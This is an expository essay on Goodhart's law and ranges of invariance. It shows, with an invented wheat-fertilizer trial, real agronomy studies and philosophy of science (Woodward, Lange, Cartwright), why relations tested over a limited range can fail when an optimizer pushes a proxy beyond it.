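# Whether tested causal relations still hold when a proxy is optimized to extremes

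## Proxies, interventions and optimizers

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure or control. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics may go by their test scores. The goal, here understanding, is written V, and the proxy, here the test scores, is written U. Proxies are common because higher U has often gone with higher V under the conditions in which people have observed both. Those observations don't settle whether the relation continues when someone pushes U to values nobody has seen before. Economists, statisticians, engineers and philosophers of science have studied this question, and more recently so have researchers who train AI systems to maximize a numerical score.

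An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those with high values of a given quantity. A plant breeder who grows a thousand seedlings and keeps the ten tallest is optimizing for height. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must run the search internally and explicitly represent the quantity being optimized. The algorithm that trains a neural network qualifies, since it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that do well. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search that produced its shape.

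Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about optimizing proxies. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four ways this can happen, from noise in the proxy to people gaming it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies gaming by people who know the formula that will score them and pay to alter its inputs. A statistician who ignores this gets predictions that are too high, and the error grows with the weight the formula puts on the altered inputs. A proxy can also fail when nobody games it, as an example from a wheat field shows.

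### An invented field trial

Suppose that agronomists test a fertilizer on plots of wheat, assigning each plot at random a dose x between 0 and 100 kg per hectare. The trial and all its numbers are an invention, which has the advantage that the truth is available in full. The fertilizer raises yield by

y = 0.05x − 0.0001x²

tonnes per hectare. The first term is the benefit, 50 kg of grain for each kilogram of fertilizer. The second is a harm that grows with the square of the dose, so each further kilogram helps less than the one before and eventually does damage.

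The agronomists do not know this formula, so they fit a straight line, y = 0.04x, to the data from their plots. The true curve lies above the line by 0.0001x(100 − x), which is zero at both ends of the trial and peaks at 0.25 tonnes, at 50 kg. Yields from plots with the same dose differ by more than that because of soil, drainage and pests, so the line fits about as well as the curve would, and it is simpler.

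| Dose (kg per hectare) | Gain according to the line (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 250 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a planning program uses the line to pick the dose with the highest predicted yield, up to 500 kg. The goal V is the gain in yield. The proxy U is the dose, since the predicted gain is 0.04 times the dose and maximizing one maximizes the other. The program picks 500 kg, for which the line predicts a gain of 20 tonnes, but the true gain is 0. The best choice was 250 kg, which would have gained 6.25 tonnes. The search correctly found the maximum of the formula it was given. With a ceiling of 100 kg, the same program would have picked 100 kg and gained 4 tonnes, as predicted.

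Real cereals behave somewhat like this. van Grinsven, Ebanyat and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates*, pooled 25 long-term trials of wheat, maize and barley, with nitrogen rates from 0 to 300 kg per hectare, and fitted the same kind of quadratic curve. It peaks near 234 kg of available nitrogen, including what the soil and air supply. They give pests and lodging (stalks falling over) as examples of what limits yield at high doses. When they predicted each site from the others, their typical error was about half a tonne per hectare, twice the largest gap between line and curve in the invented trial. Extended past the data, their curve returns to zero near 470 kg, but none of the trials went that far. The zero at 500 kg in the example is therefore an assumption that agronomists have not shown to hold for real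 wheat.

Rice yields provide a real example of the misleading straight line. In *Optimizing Nitrogen Fertilization to Enhance Productivity and Profitability of Upland Rice*, Hussain, Mulla and colleagues (2023) grew rice in southern Thailand with 0, 30, 60 and 90 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and yields rose in what looked like a straight line. They then used a computer model of rice growth, calibrated on the same trials, to simulate doses up to 240 kg. The simulated yields levelled off at around 150 to 180 kg. No plot in the trial received that much nitrogen, so the evidence for the plateau depends on how accurately the model represents plant physiology.

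### Interventions and causal structure

The agronomists assigned the doses by lot so that they could tell the effect of the fertilizer from the effect of the soil. If they had surveyed farms instead, they might have found that the farmers with the best soil also bought the most fertilizer. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who joined the Rothamsted research station in England in 1919, worked out this remedy for field trials. According to *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments*, his 1925 textbook first set out randomization for a broad audience, along with replication and the grouping of similar plots.

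Setting a dose only by lottery is an example of an intervention, a change to one variable made from outside the system that affects other variables only through that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention, from the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. First, the lottery alone must determine the dose. Second, the lottery must affect yield only through the dose, which would not be the case if workers weeded the high-dose plots more carefully. Third, nothing that influences yield in some other way may influence the lottery. Fourth, the other causes of yield, such as rainfall, must stay as they were.

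The agronomists also record a second proxy besides the dose, which is how green the leaves are. In the invented field, fertilizer makes leaves greener and raises yield, but greenness doesn't affect yield. Greener plots still give more grain because both come from the fertilizer. The causal structure of a system is the set of direct influences among its variables, usually drawn as a diagram of arrows. Here the arrows run from fertilizer to greenness and from fertilizer to yield, but not from greenness to yield. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same structure. Air pressure drives both the barometer reading and the storm, so the reading is a good guide to the weather, but moving the needle by hand will not bring rain.

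The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. P(yield | greenness = g) is the distribution of yields among plots whose leaves have greenness g. P(yield | do(greenness = g)) is the distribution that would result if someone intervened to give the leaves greenness g, for instance by painting them. In the example, only the first distribution changes with g. An optimizer that is set to maximize greenness and can use paint will therefore make the fields very green without increasing the yield.

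It is easy to suppose that a good enough fertilizer trial would reveal this. It would not, and some algebra shows why. Write g for greenness, let e₁ and e₂ stand for everything unmeasured, and suppose that within the trial all the relations are roughly straight lines:

g = ax + e₁

y = bx + cg + e₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = (b + ac)x + (ce₁ + e₂).

The original equation for y implies that an extra unit of greenness adds c tonnes of grain, whereas the substituted one implies that it adds none and that any remaining link between greenness and yield comes from something unobserved, such as soil moisture, that affects both. Both equations imply the same correlations among dose, greenness and yield, even when the dose is random, so telling them apart requires an intervention on greenness. The agronomists intervened on fertilizer, so their experiment measured the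 effect of fertilizer and could not show which equation is causally correct.

Farmers in developing countries often use leaf greenness as a proxy for how much nitrogen a crop needs. *Using Hand-Held Chlorophyll Meters and Canopy Reflectance Sensors for Fertilizer Nitrogen Management* (Ali, 2020) reports this practice, and also that in maize the readings of a hand-held chlorophyll meter track the fertilizer dose well. The recommended practice with such a meter is to keep the leaves above a threshold, a much milder goal than making them as green as possible. The invented example simplifies, since real chlorophyll takes part in photosynthesis, but greener leaves do not always photosynthesize more. "Cosmetic" stay-green plants keep their chlorophyll as they age, while their photosynthesis is no better than that of ordinary plants at the same stage. Most of the stay-green mutants described so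 far are of this sort, according to *Transcriptome and Metabolome Analysis of a Late-Senescent Vegetable Soybean during Seed Development*. A breeder who selected for green leaves late in the season could easily end up with them.

### Functional form and environment

A diagram of arrows doesn't show how much one variable changes another. This relationship is called the functional form, and it might be a straight line or a curve that turns down. The agronomists correctly drew an arrow from fertilizer to yield but assumed the wrong form. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats a wrong arrow and a wrong form as separate mistakes, and illustrates the second with the energy use of animals at rest. Biologists once expected it to rise with the 2/3 power of body mass, until Max Kleiber found in the early 1930s that the 3/4 power fits better. For an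 animal twice as heavy as another, the two rules' predictions differ by 6%. For one 10,000 times as heavy, roughly a lion compared with a mouse, they differ by a factor of more than two.

An environment is a setting or source of data that differs from others in some background conditions. Wheat trials in England show how much these conditions can matter. On commercial farms, van Grinsven and colleagues report, plots without fertilizer yielded 5.0 tonnes per hectare in the first year, because the soil still held nitrogen from earlier seasons. On the long-running Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, where each plot has had the same dose every year, unfertilized plots yielded only 1.7 tonnes. Both sets of trials reached the same maximum of about 9.1 tonnes, so the first kilograms of fertilizer raise yields far more at Broadbalk than on the commercial farms.

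Statisticians who work with several environments look for relations that do not vary in this way. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) assumes that in every environment the outcome is the same function of its causes plus noise from the same distribution, although the distribution of the causes may differ. A relation is called invariant if it stays the same when specified things change. To pool their 25 trials, van Grinsven and colleagues had to restate the relation in such a form, so they added the soil's own nitrogen to the dose and divided each yield by the maximum for its site. The resulting curve still failed for lowland rice in India and Nepal, where the response across four trials was much weaker and showed no maximum.

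### Three ranges

The tested range of a relation is the set of values and background conditions under which someone has checked it. For the invented trial, that means doses from 0 to 100 kg in those fields, with that variety of wheat and the weather of those seasons. Statisticians call the set of values that a variable takes in the data its support. The tested range includes the support of x, which here is the doses, as well as the background conditions.

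The range of invariance is the set of values and background conditions under which a relation holds, whether or not anyone knows it. It differs from one relation to another. "More fertilizer gives more grain" holds up to 250 kg, while "The gain is 0.04x, to within a quarter of a tonne" holds only up to about 121 kg. The quadratic formula is stipulated to hold up to 500 kg. For the claim that greener leaves cause more grain, the range is empty, because painting the leaves greener doesn't increase grain at any shade, so even a moderate change is enough to show that the claim is false.

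The reached range is the set of values and background conditions that the optimizer will bring about. For the planning program, it is a dose of 500 kg and whatever effects that dose has on the soil and groundwater. The range depends on what the optimizer is maximizing and what options it has, so a ceiling of 100 kg would have made the straight line harmless.

The question is when evidence from the tested range shows that the range of invariance covers the reached range. This is different from asking whether the proxy causes the goal. Even if the agronomists repeated their trial on ten thousand plots and established beyond doubt that fertilizer raises yield between 0 and 100 kg, the program would still ruin the harvest if it followed the simplest rule they had drawn from the trial. Evidence from the tested range can sometimes be enough, however. Any farmer would rightly trust a trial that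 stopped at 100 kg to predict the effect of 101 kg.

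## What a range of invariance is

A generalization's range of invariance is the set of changes under which it holds. The philosopher James Woodward, who calls this set the domain of invariance, developed the idea of invariance to say what makes an explanation work. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) proposes that a generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. This requirement is weaker than the one many philosophers held, that to explain an event one must derive it from a law of nature that has no exceptions. Under that stricter requirement, biology and economics explain very little, since nearly all their generalizations fail somewhere.

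One of Woodward's examples is close to the wheat field. Suppose that the height of a plant obeys

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertilizer, and U everything else that affects height. The equation is causal if, for some changes in water, adding ΔX₁ adds a₁ΔX₁ to the height and leaves the coefficients and the straight-line form as they were. It doesn't have to be true of every amount. Woodward takes it as obvious that the equation breaks down for some amounts of water and fertilizer, and still counts it as an explanation of why plants within its domain grow as they do.

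### Changes in the background and in the variables

A generalization may or may not hold when background conditions change, or when the variables in it change, and Woodward distinguishes these two kinds of change. For example, Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between two masses at a distance r. The law still holds if we paint the masses, give them an electric charge or move both of them together, which are all background changes. It also holds under a wide range of changes in its own variables, the masses and the distance.

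Only the second kind can show that a relation is causal, because any true generalization holds under many background changes. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes." This would remain true if Mars were somewhere else or the air pressure in Paris rose, but a penny put into the pocket would not become a dime. Adding another dime would not test the generalization, since that coin would be a dime wherever it was. The link between a barometer and a storm fails in the same way. To test it, Woodward suggests letting a random number generator choose a high or low reading and fixing the dial there with a nail. After enough repetitions, the readings would be unrelated to the weather.

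Such a link can look very reliable until someone does this. Woodward (2001) points out in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that a correlation between two effects of a common cause holds even when the effects change, as long as the common cause changes them. In the invented wheat field, greenness and yield would rise and fall together for decades if fertilizer were the only thing that altered greenness.

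A relation can also hold for many values of its own variables but depend heavily on background conditions. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and measuring how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The formula might be very accurate for every ordinary pedal position, but a hill, a headwind, a different fuel or a clean set of spark plugs would make it wrong. Pressing the pedal hard enough to break it would also make the formula wrong, but that failure comes from an extreme value of one of the formula's own variables.

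The way one writes the relation determines where the line between the two kinds falls. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) compares Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's laws. Galileo's law, that an object falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds, is wrong on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so moving from Earth to Mars becomes a change in the variables, and the laws remain correct. Van Grinsven and colleagues did something similar when they added the soil's own nitrogen to the dose.

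How a variable reaches its value can also matter. Hitchcock and Woodward return to the plant and imagine a gardener who withholds water all season, then pours on the whole season's worth on the last day. The total is the same as under steady watering, but the plant will be much shorter than the equation predicts. They suggest replacing the total with a separate variable for each week's water. Someone who has tested only steady watering has tested only one way of reaching each total, and a planner looking for the easiest way might well choose the single soaking.

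### Comparing ranges

Invariance comes in degrees, and sometimes it is easy to say which of two relations has more of it. The ideal gas law says that for one mole of gas PV = RT, where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature and R a constant. The van der Waals equation adds two corrections:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

Here a reflects the attraction between molecules and b their size. In a thin gas both corrections are negligible and the two equations agree. In a dense gas the ideal gas law fails, while the van der Waals equation still holds in at least some conditions. The van der Waals equation's range includes the ideal gas law's whole range plus these conditions, so it is larger on any sensible measure.

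Often neither range contains the other. Suppose one rule for predicting yield holds for doses up to 100 kg in any weather, and another holds up to 300 kg but only in wet years. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that when ranges overlap like this, it may be reasonable to prefer the relation whose range has the actual case more squarely inside it. Woodward also argues that each science treats some changes as more important than others. Economists, for example, care more about whether a relation holds when people's knowledge and expectations change than about whether it would hold in a nuclear war. Between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a government could not exploit this pattern for long. Higher inflation lowers unemployment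 only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a change in their own favour, and they soon stop making that mistake. If Lucas was right, the curve fails under the changes in expectations that a government would cause by using it, and economists count this against the curve.

*Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that no such comparison gives a satisfactory measure of how good an explanation is. Counting interventions does not work, because every range contains infinitely many. For example, if one hand movement on a gear stick puts a car into third gear, so will endless slight variations of it. Measuring the length of a range does not work either, because the result depends on the scale. The range from 10 to 100 kg is ten times as long as the range from 1 to 10 kg on an ordinary scale, but the same length on a logarithmic one. Ranges of different quantities, such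 as kilograms of fertilizer and millimetres of rain, also have no common unit. The paper rejects importance and variety as measures too. It compares two generalizations that might explain why some water in a freezer is frozen, and argues that the one that does worse on both measures gives the better explanation, because it picks out a cause that better fits the effect.

These are serious problems for a theory of explanation, but they matter much less to someone deciding whether to act on a relation. A farmer who plans to use 80 kg in a dry year can rely on the first of the two rules above but not the second, even though the second extends to three times the dose. The farmer only has to know whether the range of invariance includes the reached range, not how large it is overall.

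### From "causal" to "causal over some range"

In a later blog post, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward separates whether X causes Y from how invariant the relation between them is. The first is a yes or no question, and the answer is yes if Y changes under some interventions on X. Invariance comes in degrees. Someone can therefore know for certain that X causes Y and know almost nothing about how far any particular relation between them extends.

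The fertilizer example shows how little the yes or no answer settles. According to the true formula, moving from a dose of x₁ to a dose of x₂ changes the yield by

(x₂ − x₁)(0.05 − 0.0001(x₁ + x₂))

tonnes per hectare. For two different doses this is zero only if they add up to 500 kg. Almost any change of dose therefore makes a difference, and "Fertilizer affects yield" is true all the way from 0 to 500 kg. Going from 0 to 100 kg adds 4 tonnes, and going from 400 to 500 kg removes 4 tonnes. The second result is just as good evidence for the causal claim as the first. The claim held even at the 500 kg that the planning program chose.

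The causal claim can also be true when an experiment finds no effect. Plots given 200 kg of fertilizer and plots given 300 kg would both gain 6 tonnes, so a trial comparing only those doses would suggest that fertilizer does nothing.

Knowing that a relation is causal is not enough to infer that it holds any given distance beyond the cases tested, however small. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that an explanatory relation must hold under every relevant intervention within some neighbourhood of the actual values. This excludes formulas such as a doctored version of Galileo's law, with extra terms that vanish at a few chosen heights, so that it gives the right answer at those heights and a wrong one in between. But they set no minimum size for the neighbourhood, so it could be as narrow as a gram of fertilizer. Even inferring from 100 kg to 101 kg therefore requires knowing something about crops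 besides the fact that fertilizer affects yield.

The range also depends on how accurate a relation has to be. For the agronomists' straight line, the ranges are:

| Permitted error (tonnes per hectare) | Doses at which the line is accurate enough (kg per hectare) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 to 11, and 89 to 109 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 121 |
| 1 | 0 to 162 |
| 2 | 0 to 200 |

Under the strictest standard, the range has a gap in the middle of the tested doses, where the line is furthest below the curve. Under the loosest, the range extends to twice the highest dose tested. Accepting even larger errors would not extend it much further, since the line is wrong by 20 tonnes at 500 kg. The agronomists could discover the gap by testing more plots at 50 kg, but they could not calculate any of the upper limits from their data, because each depends on the shape of the curve above 100 kg.

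### Whether the condition is too weak

If one successful intervention is enough to make a relation causal, then knowing that a relation is causal may seem to tell us too little to guide action. The philosopher Joshua Knobe gives an example in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*. Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. She has genes that make her skin dark, and she cannot read. In that society, an intervention on her genes would have changed whether she learned to read, so the relation between her genes and her illiteracy meets Woodward's condition. But anyone who concluded that illiteracy is a genetic problem would look for a remedy in genes, when the remedy is to stop denying people schooling.

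Woodward, replying to Knobe, agrees that the relation meets the minimal condition and that most people would still find it misleading to say that the genes cause her illiteracy. On this account, the relation is defective because it depends on racism and would vanish without it. Standard measures of heritability don't capture this dependence and would put the heritability of illiteracy in such a society close to 1. More generally, Woodward treats being causal as only a threshold, above which relations differ greatly in how invariant they are. A shot through the heart at close range would kill in almost any weather and whatever the victim's income, but where a sheet of paper lands when dropped from a tall building depends on the exact wind and traffic. More invariant relations, Woodward says, are more "exportable" to new situations and give more control. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward,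 "Making Things Happen"*, reads the theory similarly, as holding that a relation explains nothing unless it is stable under changes in the variables, and that one the environment disrupts too easily is of little scientific interest.

A narrow relation can still be useful to someone who stays inside its range. Woodward cites Eric Veblen's study of the *Manchester Union Leader*, a conservative New Hampshire newspaper, and the elections of 1960 to 1972. When the paper's coverage of its preferred candidate went from less favourable than average to more favourable, the candidate's vote rose by 22 percent. If the relation was causal, the owners could use it to move votes in those years. Woodward doubts that it would have held if the paper had begun endorsing liberals.

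Degrees of invariance therefore answer the complaint that all causal relations come out alike. They help a planner only if the planner can find out how invariant a given relation is. Woodward argues that one need not know exactly where a relation's domain ends, and that physicists used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism successfully long before they knew where those equations fail. But one does have to know that the case at hand lies inside the domain. The agronomists knew that 80 kg did but had no evidence that 500 kg did.

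People can also misjudge how robust a relation is, because they cannot think about every possible change. Knobe reports experiments in which people were more likely to consider possibilities they thought good, even ones they believed very improbable. This is why a world without racism comes to mind in Samantha's case. Woodward accepts that values affect which changes people attend to, but says it is an objective matter whether a relation would hold under a given change. An agronomist who worries about drought may check the straight line carefully in dry years and never consider a dose five times the largest in the trial.

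## Where empirical laws stop holding

The straight line for wheat, which came from only one invented trial, fails at five times the highest tested dose. Laws that people have tested for centuries also fail outside some range of values. Physicists call this range a law's domain of validity, and for several of these laws they know roughly where the failure begins and how large it becomes.

### Three laws and their limits

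Under Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it: F = kx, where F is the force, x the stretch and k the stiffness. The law also holds for a steel wire, up to a limit. A typical mild steel wire 1 metre long and 1 square millimetre in cross-section stretches by 0.5 mm for every 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg mass. At about 250 newtons it reaches its elastic limit, beyond which layers of atoms slide past one another and the wire no longer returns to its original length. At 400 newtons Hooke's law predicts a stretch of 2 mm, but the real wire stretches by more than 100 mm and is close to breaking.

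In a dense gas the ideal gas law, PV = RT, needs the van der Waals corrections. Take one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 47 °C. With volumes in litres and pressures in bar, RT is 26.6, a is 3.64 and b is 0.0427. In a volume of 0.1 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 26.6/0.1 = 266 bar. The van der Waals equation gives

P = 26.6/(0.1 − 0.0427) − 3.64/0.1² ≈ 464 − 364 = 100 bar,

which is close to the real value.

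| Volume of one mole (litres) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) | Real pressure (bar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.064 | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| 0.1 | 266 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | 532 | about 2,200 | about 300 |

Near atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation differ by 0.4%. At 0.1 litres, the ideal gas law is wrong by a factor of more than two. At 0.05 litres, the van der Waals equation is wrong by a factor of seven, a larger error than the ideal gas law's, because the volume is barely larger than b and the equation's first term divides by a number close to zero.

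In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds, the Newtonian value is too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². For the Parker Solar Probe, which passes the Sun at about 190 km per second, the error is about three parts in ten million. The Newtonian value is 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 69% too low at nine tenths.

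Some of these failures are easier to predict from earlier measurements than others. The Newtonian error grows smoothly from the lowest speeds, so someone who could measure energies to within 0.1% would notice it well before a tenth of the speed of light. But the steel wire stretches almost exactly in proportion to the weight up to 20 kg, and measuring the stretch more precisely in that range would reveal very little about what happens at 40 kg.

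### Other things equal

A law can also fail because something it does not mention interferes. Scientists often allow for this by adding "other things equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) separates two meanings of the phrase. A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely if the road, the car and the weather do not change. An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. Planets move in ellipses under this kind of clause, because a pull from another star would spoil the ellipse even if the pull stayed constant. Some laws need both clauses. A rise in demand, for instance, raises prices if supply stays the same and the government has not fixed the price.

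A randomized experiment can test a comparative law even when nobody knows what the other factors are. But strictly speaking, it strongly supports the law only for the population sampled.

Very few comparative laws hold for all values of their variables, so most also need an exclusive clause, which may have to restrict the variable the law is about. "More fertilizer gives more grain, other things equal" needs a cap on the dose, since too much fertilizer reduces the yield even if soil, rain and pests stay the same.

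Some exclusive clauses are definite, meaning we can list what they rule out. Snell's law, which gives the angle light bends when it enters a material, requires the material to have the same optical properties in every direction. Calcite doesn't have this uniformity, and it splits light into two rays, one of which doesn't obey Snell's law. Other clauses are indefinite. Birds can fly, other things equal, but a bird may have a broken wing, or oil on its feathers, or be a penguin, and no finite list covers every case. Hooke's law is somewhere in between. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn lists several conditions for it, including that nobody overstretches the spring, that the material is elastic and uniform, and that the temperature is even. He thinks physicists have worked out most of the conditions but leaves open whether they have found them all.

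### False or trivially true

Indefinite clauses such as "other things equal" lead to a dilemma, which the philosopher Marc Lange described in 1993 and credited to Carl Hempel. If "Birds can fly, other things equal" means that all birds fly, it is false because penguins can't. If it means that birds fly unless something prevents it, it seems trivially true, because we can say that something prevented any flightless bird from flying. Lange compares this to someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds another exception after each failure, such as this track or sunny Tuesdays in March, until it is clear that the claim never committed the runner to anything.

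One answer is to spell out the "other things equal" clause. Jerry Fodor suggested that a more basic science, such as neurology, could in principle supply the conditions missing from a psychological law. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey would accept a law without a list of conditions in advance, provided that whenever the law fails, some factor explains the failure and there is evidence for that factor besides the failure itself. John Earman and John Roberts replied that this lets in absurd laws, such as "All spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things equal." A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence about the structure of wood. The supposed law therefore meets the requirement, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey's proposal would also be of little use to a planner,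 who needs to know about an exception before it happens.

On invariance accounts, such as Woodward and Hitchcock's, a law can hold over a limited range, and the question is how large that range is. On Lange's related account, a law must remain true under every supposition that matters to the science in question, so economists may ignore comet strikes, which are too rare to matter to them. Scientists also don't need a complete list of exceptions. Lange's *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws* discusses the law of definite proportions, according to which a chemical compound always contains its elements in the same ratio. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, and some long-chain molecules are exceptions because their length varies. A chemist can then argue that olivine is an exception like ruby, and nylon an exception like the long-chain molecules.

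Lange objects that Woodward and Hitchcock's minimum requirement is too weak to separate laws from accidents, since a relation can meet it by holding for just two values of a variable. Lange's own account faces a charge of circularity, because it defines laws by what would remain true under various suppositions, while philosophers usually use laws to work out what would remain true. Lange answers that facts about what would have happened are basic and do not depend on laws. Even if that is right, an optimizer creates a practical problem, because it can make a rare condition common. Agronomists can reasonably ignore doses of 500 kg while no farmer uses them, but not once a planning program recommends them to every farm.

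John Stuart Mill had a different answer, that laws describe tendencies. All heavy bodies tend to fall, even a balloon, but the surrounding air overcomes the balloon's tendency. A law of this kind can be true everywhere. The objection is that a tendency does not determine what happens without a rule for combining it with other tendencies. Physicists have such a rule for forces, but one may not exist in general. Peter Lipton adds that one has to say under what conditions a tendency shows itself, and those are the same conditions that the original clause failed to list. In the wheat field, fertilizer has a tendency to raise yield and a tendency to damage the crop. At 500 kg the first adds 25 tonnes and the second removes 25 tonnes, so knowing only about the first would be more misleading than knowing about neither.

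Spohn reads the ceteris paribus clause as "other things being normal", where normal conditions are those that mostly hold in the small region of space and time where people live. This reading gives a law real content without a list of exceptions, but someone who pushes a variable to a value that has never occurred can no longer rely on the law.

### Cartwright's nomological machines

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that regular behaviour is unusual and needs special conditions. It needs what she calls a nomological machine, an arrangement of parts with stable capacities, in a stable environment, that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly. People build most such machines, as in a laboratory, but the Sun and a planet form a natural one. The parts are two masses, each with the capacity to attract the other. They also need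 shielding from other disturbances. Without the right arrangement, the same parts produce no regularity, just as a paper bag full of resistors and capacitors does not conduct a current.

A capacity can have opposite effects in different arrangements. Taxes usually raise prices, and in a model of an economy with a single good, a tax on that good always raises its price. The economist Harold Hotelling showed that with two goods, a tax on one can lower the price of either or both if the goods affect each other's supply and demand in certain ways. The tax has the same capacity in each case, and the equations come from the same principles. An economist who had studied only markets for single goods could be certain that taxes affect prices and still predict the wrong direction.

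Cartwright concludes that there may be no universal laws, even in physics. Her example, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote fluttering down in a public square. According to Newton's second law, the note's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, but physicists have no model for calculating the force of gusting wind on a crumpled note. They could infer the forces from the note's path, but this would assume the law instead of testing it. Cartwright holds that a theory extends only as far as its models fit, unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise.

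The philosopher Carl Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, replies that this rule comes close to trusting laws only where someone has already shown that they hold, which would leave no room for induction. Satisfying it for the explosions in a car engine would require deriving them from quantum mechanics, which nobody who believes in universal laws claims to be able to do. Hoefer's main positive argument is that matter everywhere consists of the same few kinds of particle. Physicists can solve the equation of quantum mechanics exactly for a hydrogen atom, and the solution matches the light that hydrogen gives off. It would be strange if the atom followed that equation in an instrument but no equation in a living room. He admits that present theories are not the final truth, and defends the existence of universal laws that physicists have yet to find.

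Cartwright answers that a hydrogen atom is subject to different influences in different places, and that the equation covers it only where the theory can represent all of them. In *Reply*, a separate response to other critics, Cartwright accepts that the evidence is not compelling on either side and that imperfect shielding is often good enough. Where scientists know how capacities combine, small disturbances usually cause small errors. But judging what is small requires knowledge of the system, since a tiny virus can badly disrupt an organism while a hard shove may barely affect a heavy machine.

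A planner doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if Hoefer is right about universal laws, nobody has written them down or can derive the yield of a wheat field from them. Hoefer recommends Cartwright's philosophy of science "wholeheartedly" to engineers and experimentalists. The relations planners use, such as a response to fertilizer or to a tax, depend on an arrangement that an optimizer may change.

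### How people learn where a limit is

A deeper theory can sometimes predict where a law will fail before anyone has seen it fail. Relativity gives the error in the Newtonian energy at every speed, including untested ones. Newton's theory likewise gave the error in Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of the long axis of its orbit. The law is exact only if the planet's mass is negligible. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its year of nearly twelve Earth years is about two days shorter than Kepler's law implies. Physicists also expect general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to fail at very small scales and high energies, because it leaves out quantum effects. These predictions are only as reliable as the deeper theory. The van der Waals equation correctly shows the ideal gas law failing at 0.1 litres, but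 at 0.05 litres it is less accurate than the ideal gas law.

Other limits can be found only by testing until the law fails. Engineers find the elastic limit of a steel by pulling samples until they stay stretched. Calculations for a perfect crystal give strengths many times too high, because real metal contains defects that let the atoms slip. The measured limit holds for samples like the ones tested, so a different alloy needs a new test.

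A failed prediction does not always mean that a law has reached its limit. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's theory. They looked for another planet instead of concluding that the law of gravitation fails at that distance from the Sun, and they found Neptune. In Cartwright's terms, the shielding had failed, because a planet missing from their calculation was disturbing the machine.

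For many relations nobody has found a limit, either because there is none or because nobody has looked far enough. Physicists have searched hard for a process that changes the total electric charge and found none, which is some evidence that none exists. The agronomists had found no limit to their straight line either, but they had never tried a dose above 100 kg, and a few plots at higher doses would have been enough to find one.

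### Models outside the conditions that tested them

Large computer models combine many relations, each with its own limits, and produce an answer for almost any input. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which people evaluate simulations only against other simulations and take the results at face value. These people risk what the paper calls a Big Surprise, a real event that their model cannot produce. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many academics and central banks assumed that markets are efficient and used models of the economy that had no financial sector. A banking collapse may well have been impossible in these models. Someone who used one to optimize economic policy would have found the best policy for a world without bank failures. Thompson and Smith list trying to optimize anything about the future as one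 sign that a person may be living in model-land.

How much we can learn about a model's limits depends on how often we can check its predictions against outcomes. Weather forecasters may run the same model every six hours for five years and compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. Thompson and Smith call such tasks weather-like. In climate-like tasks, the outcome is seen only once, or too late to help. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The same model can be good at one kind of task and poor at the other. A modern weather model can run a year ahead without trouble, but its forecast for a date that far ahead is less informative than past temperatures for that time of year.

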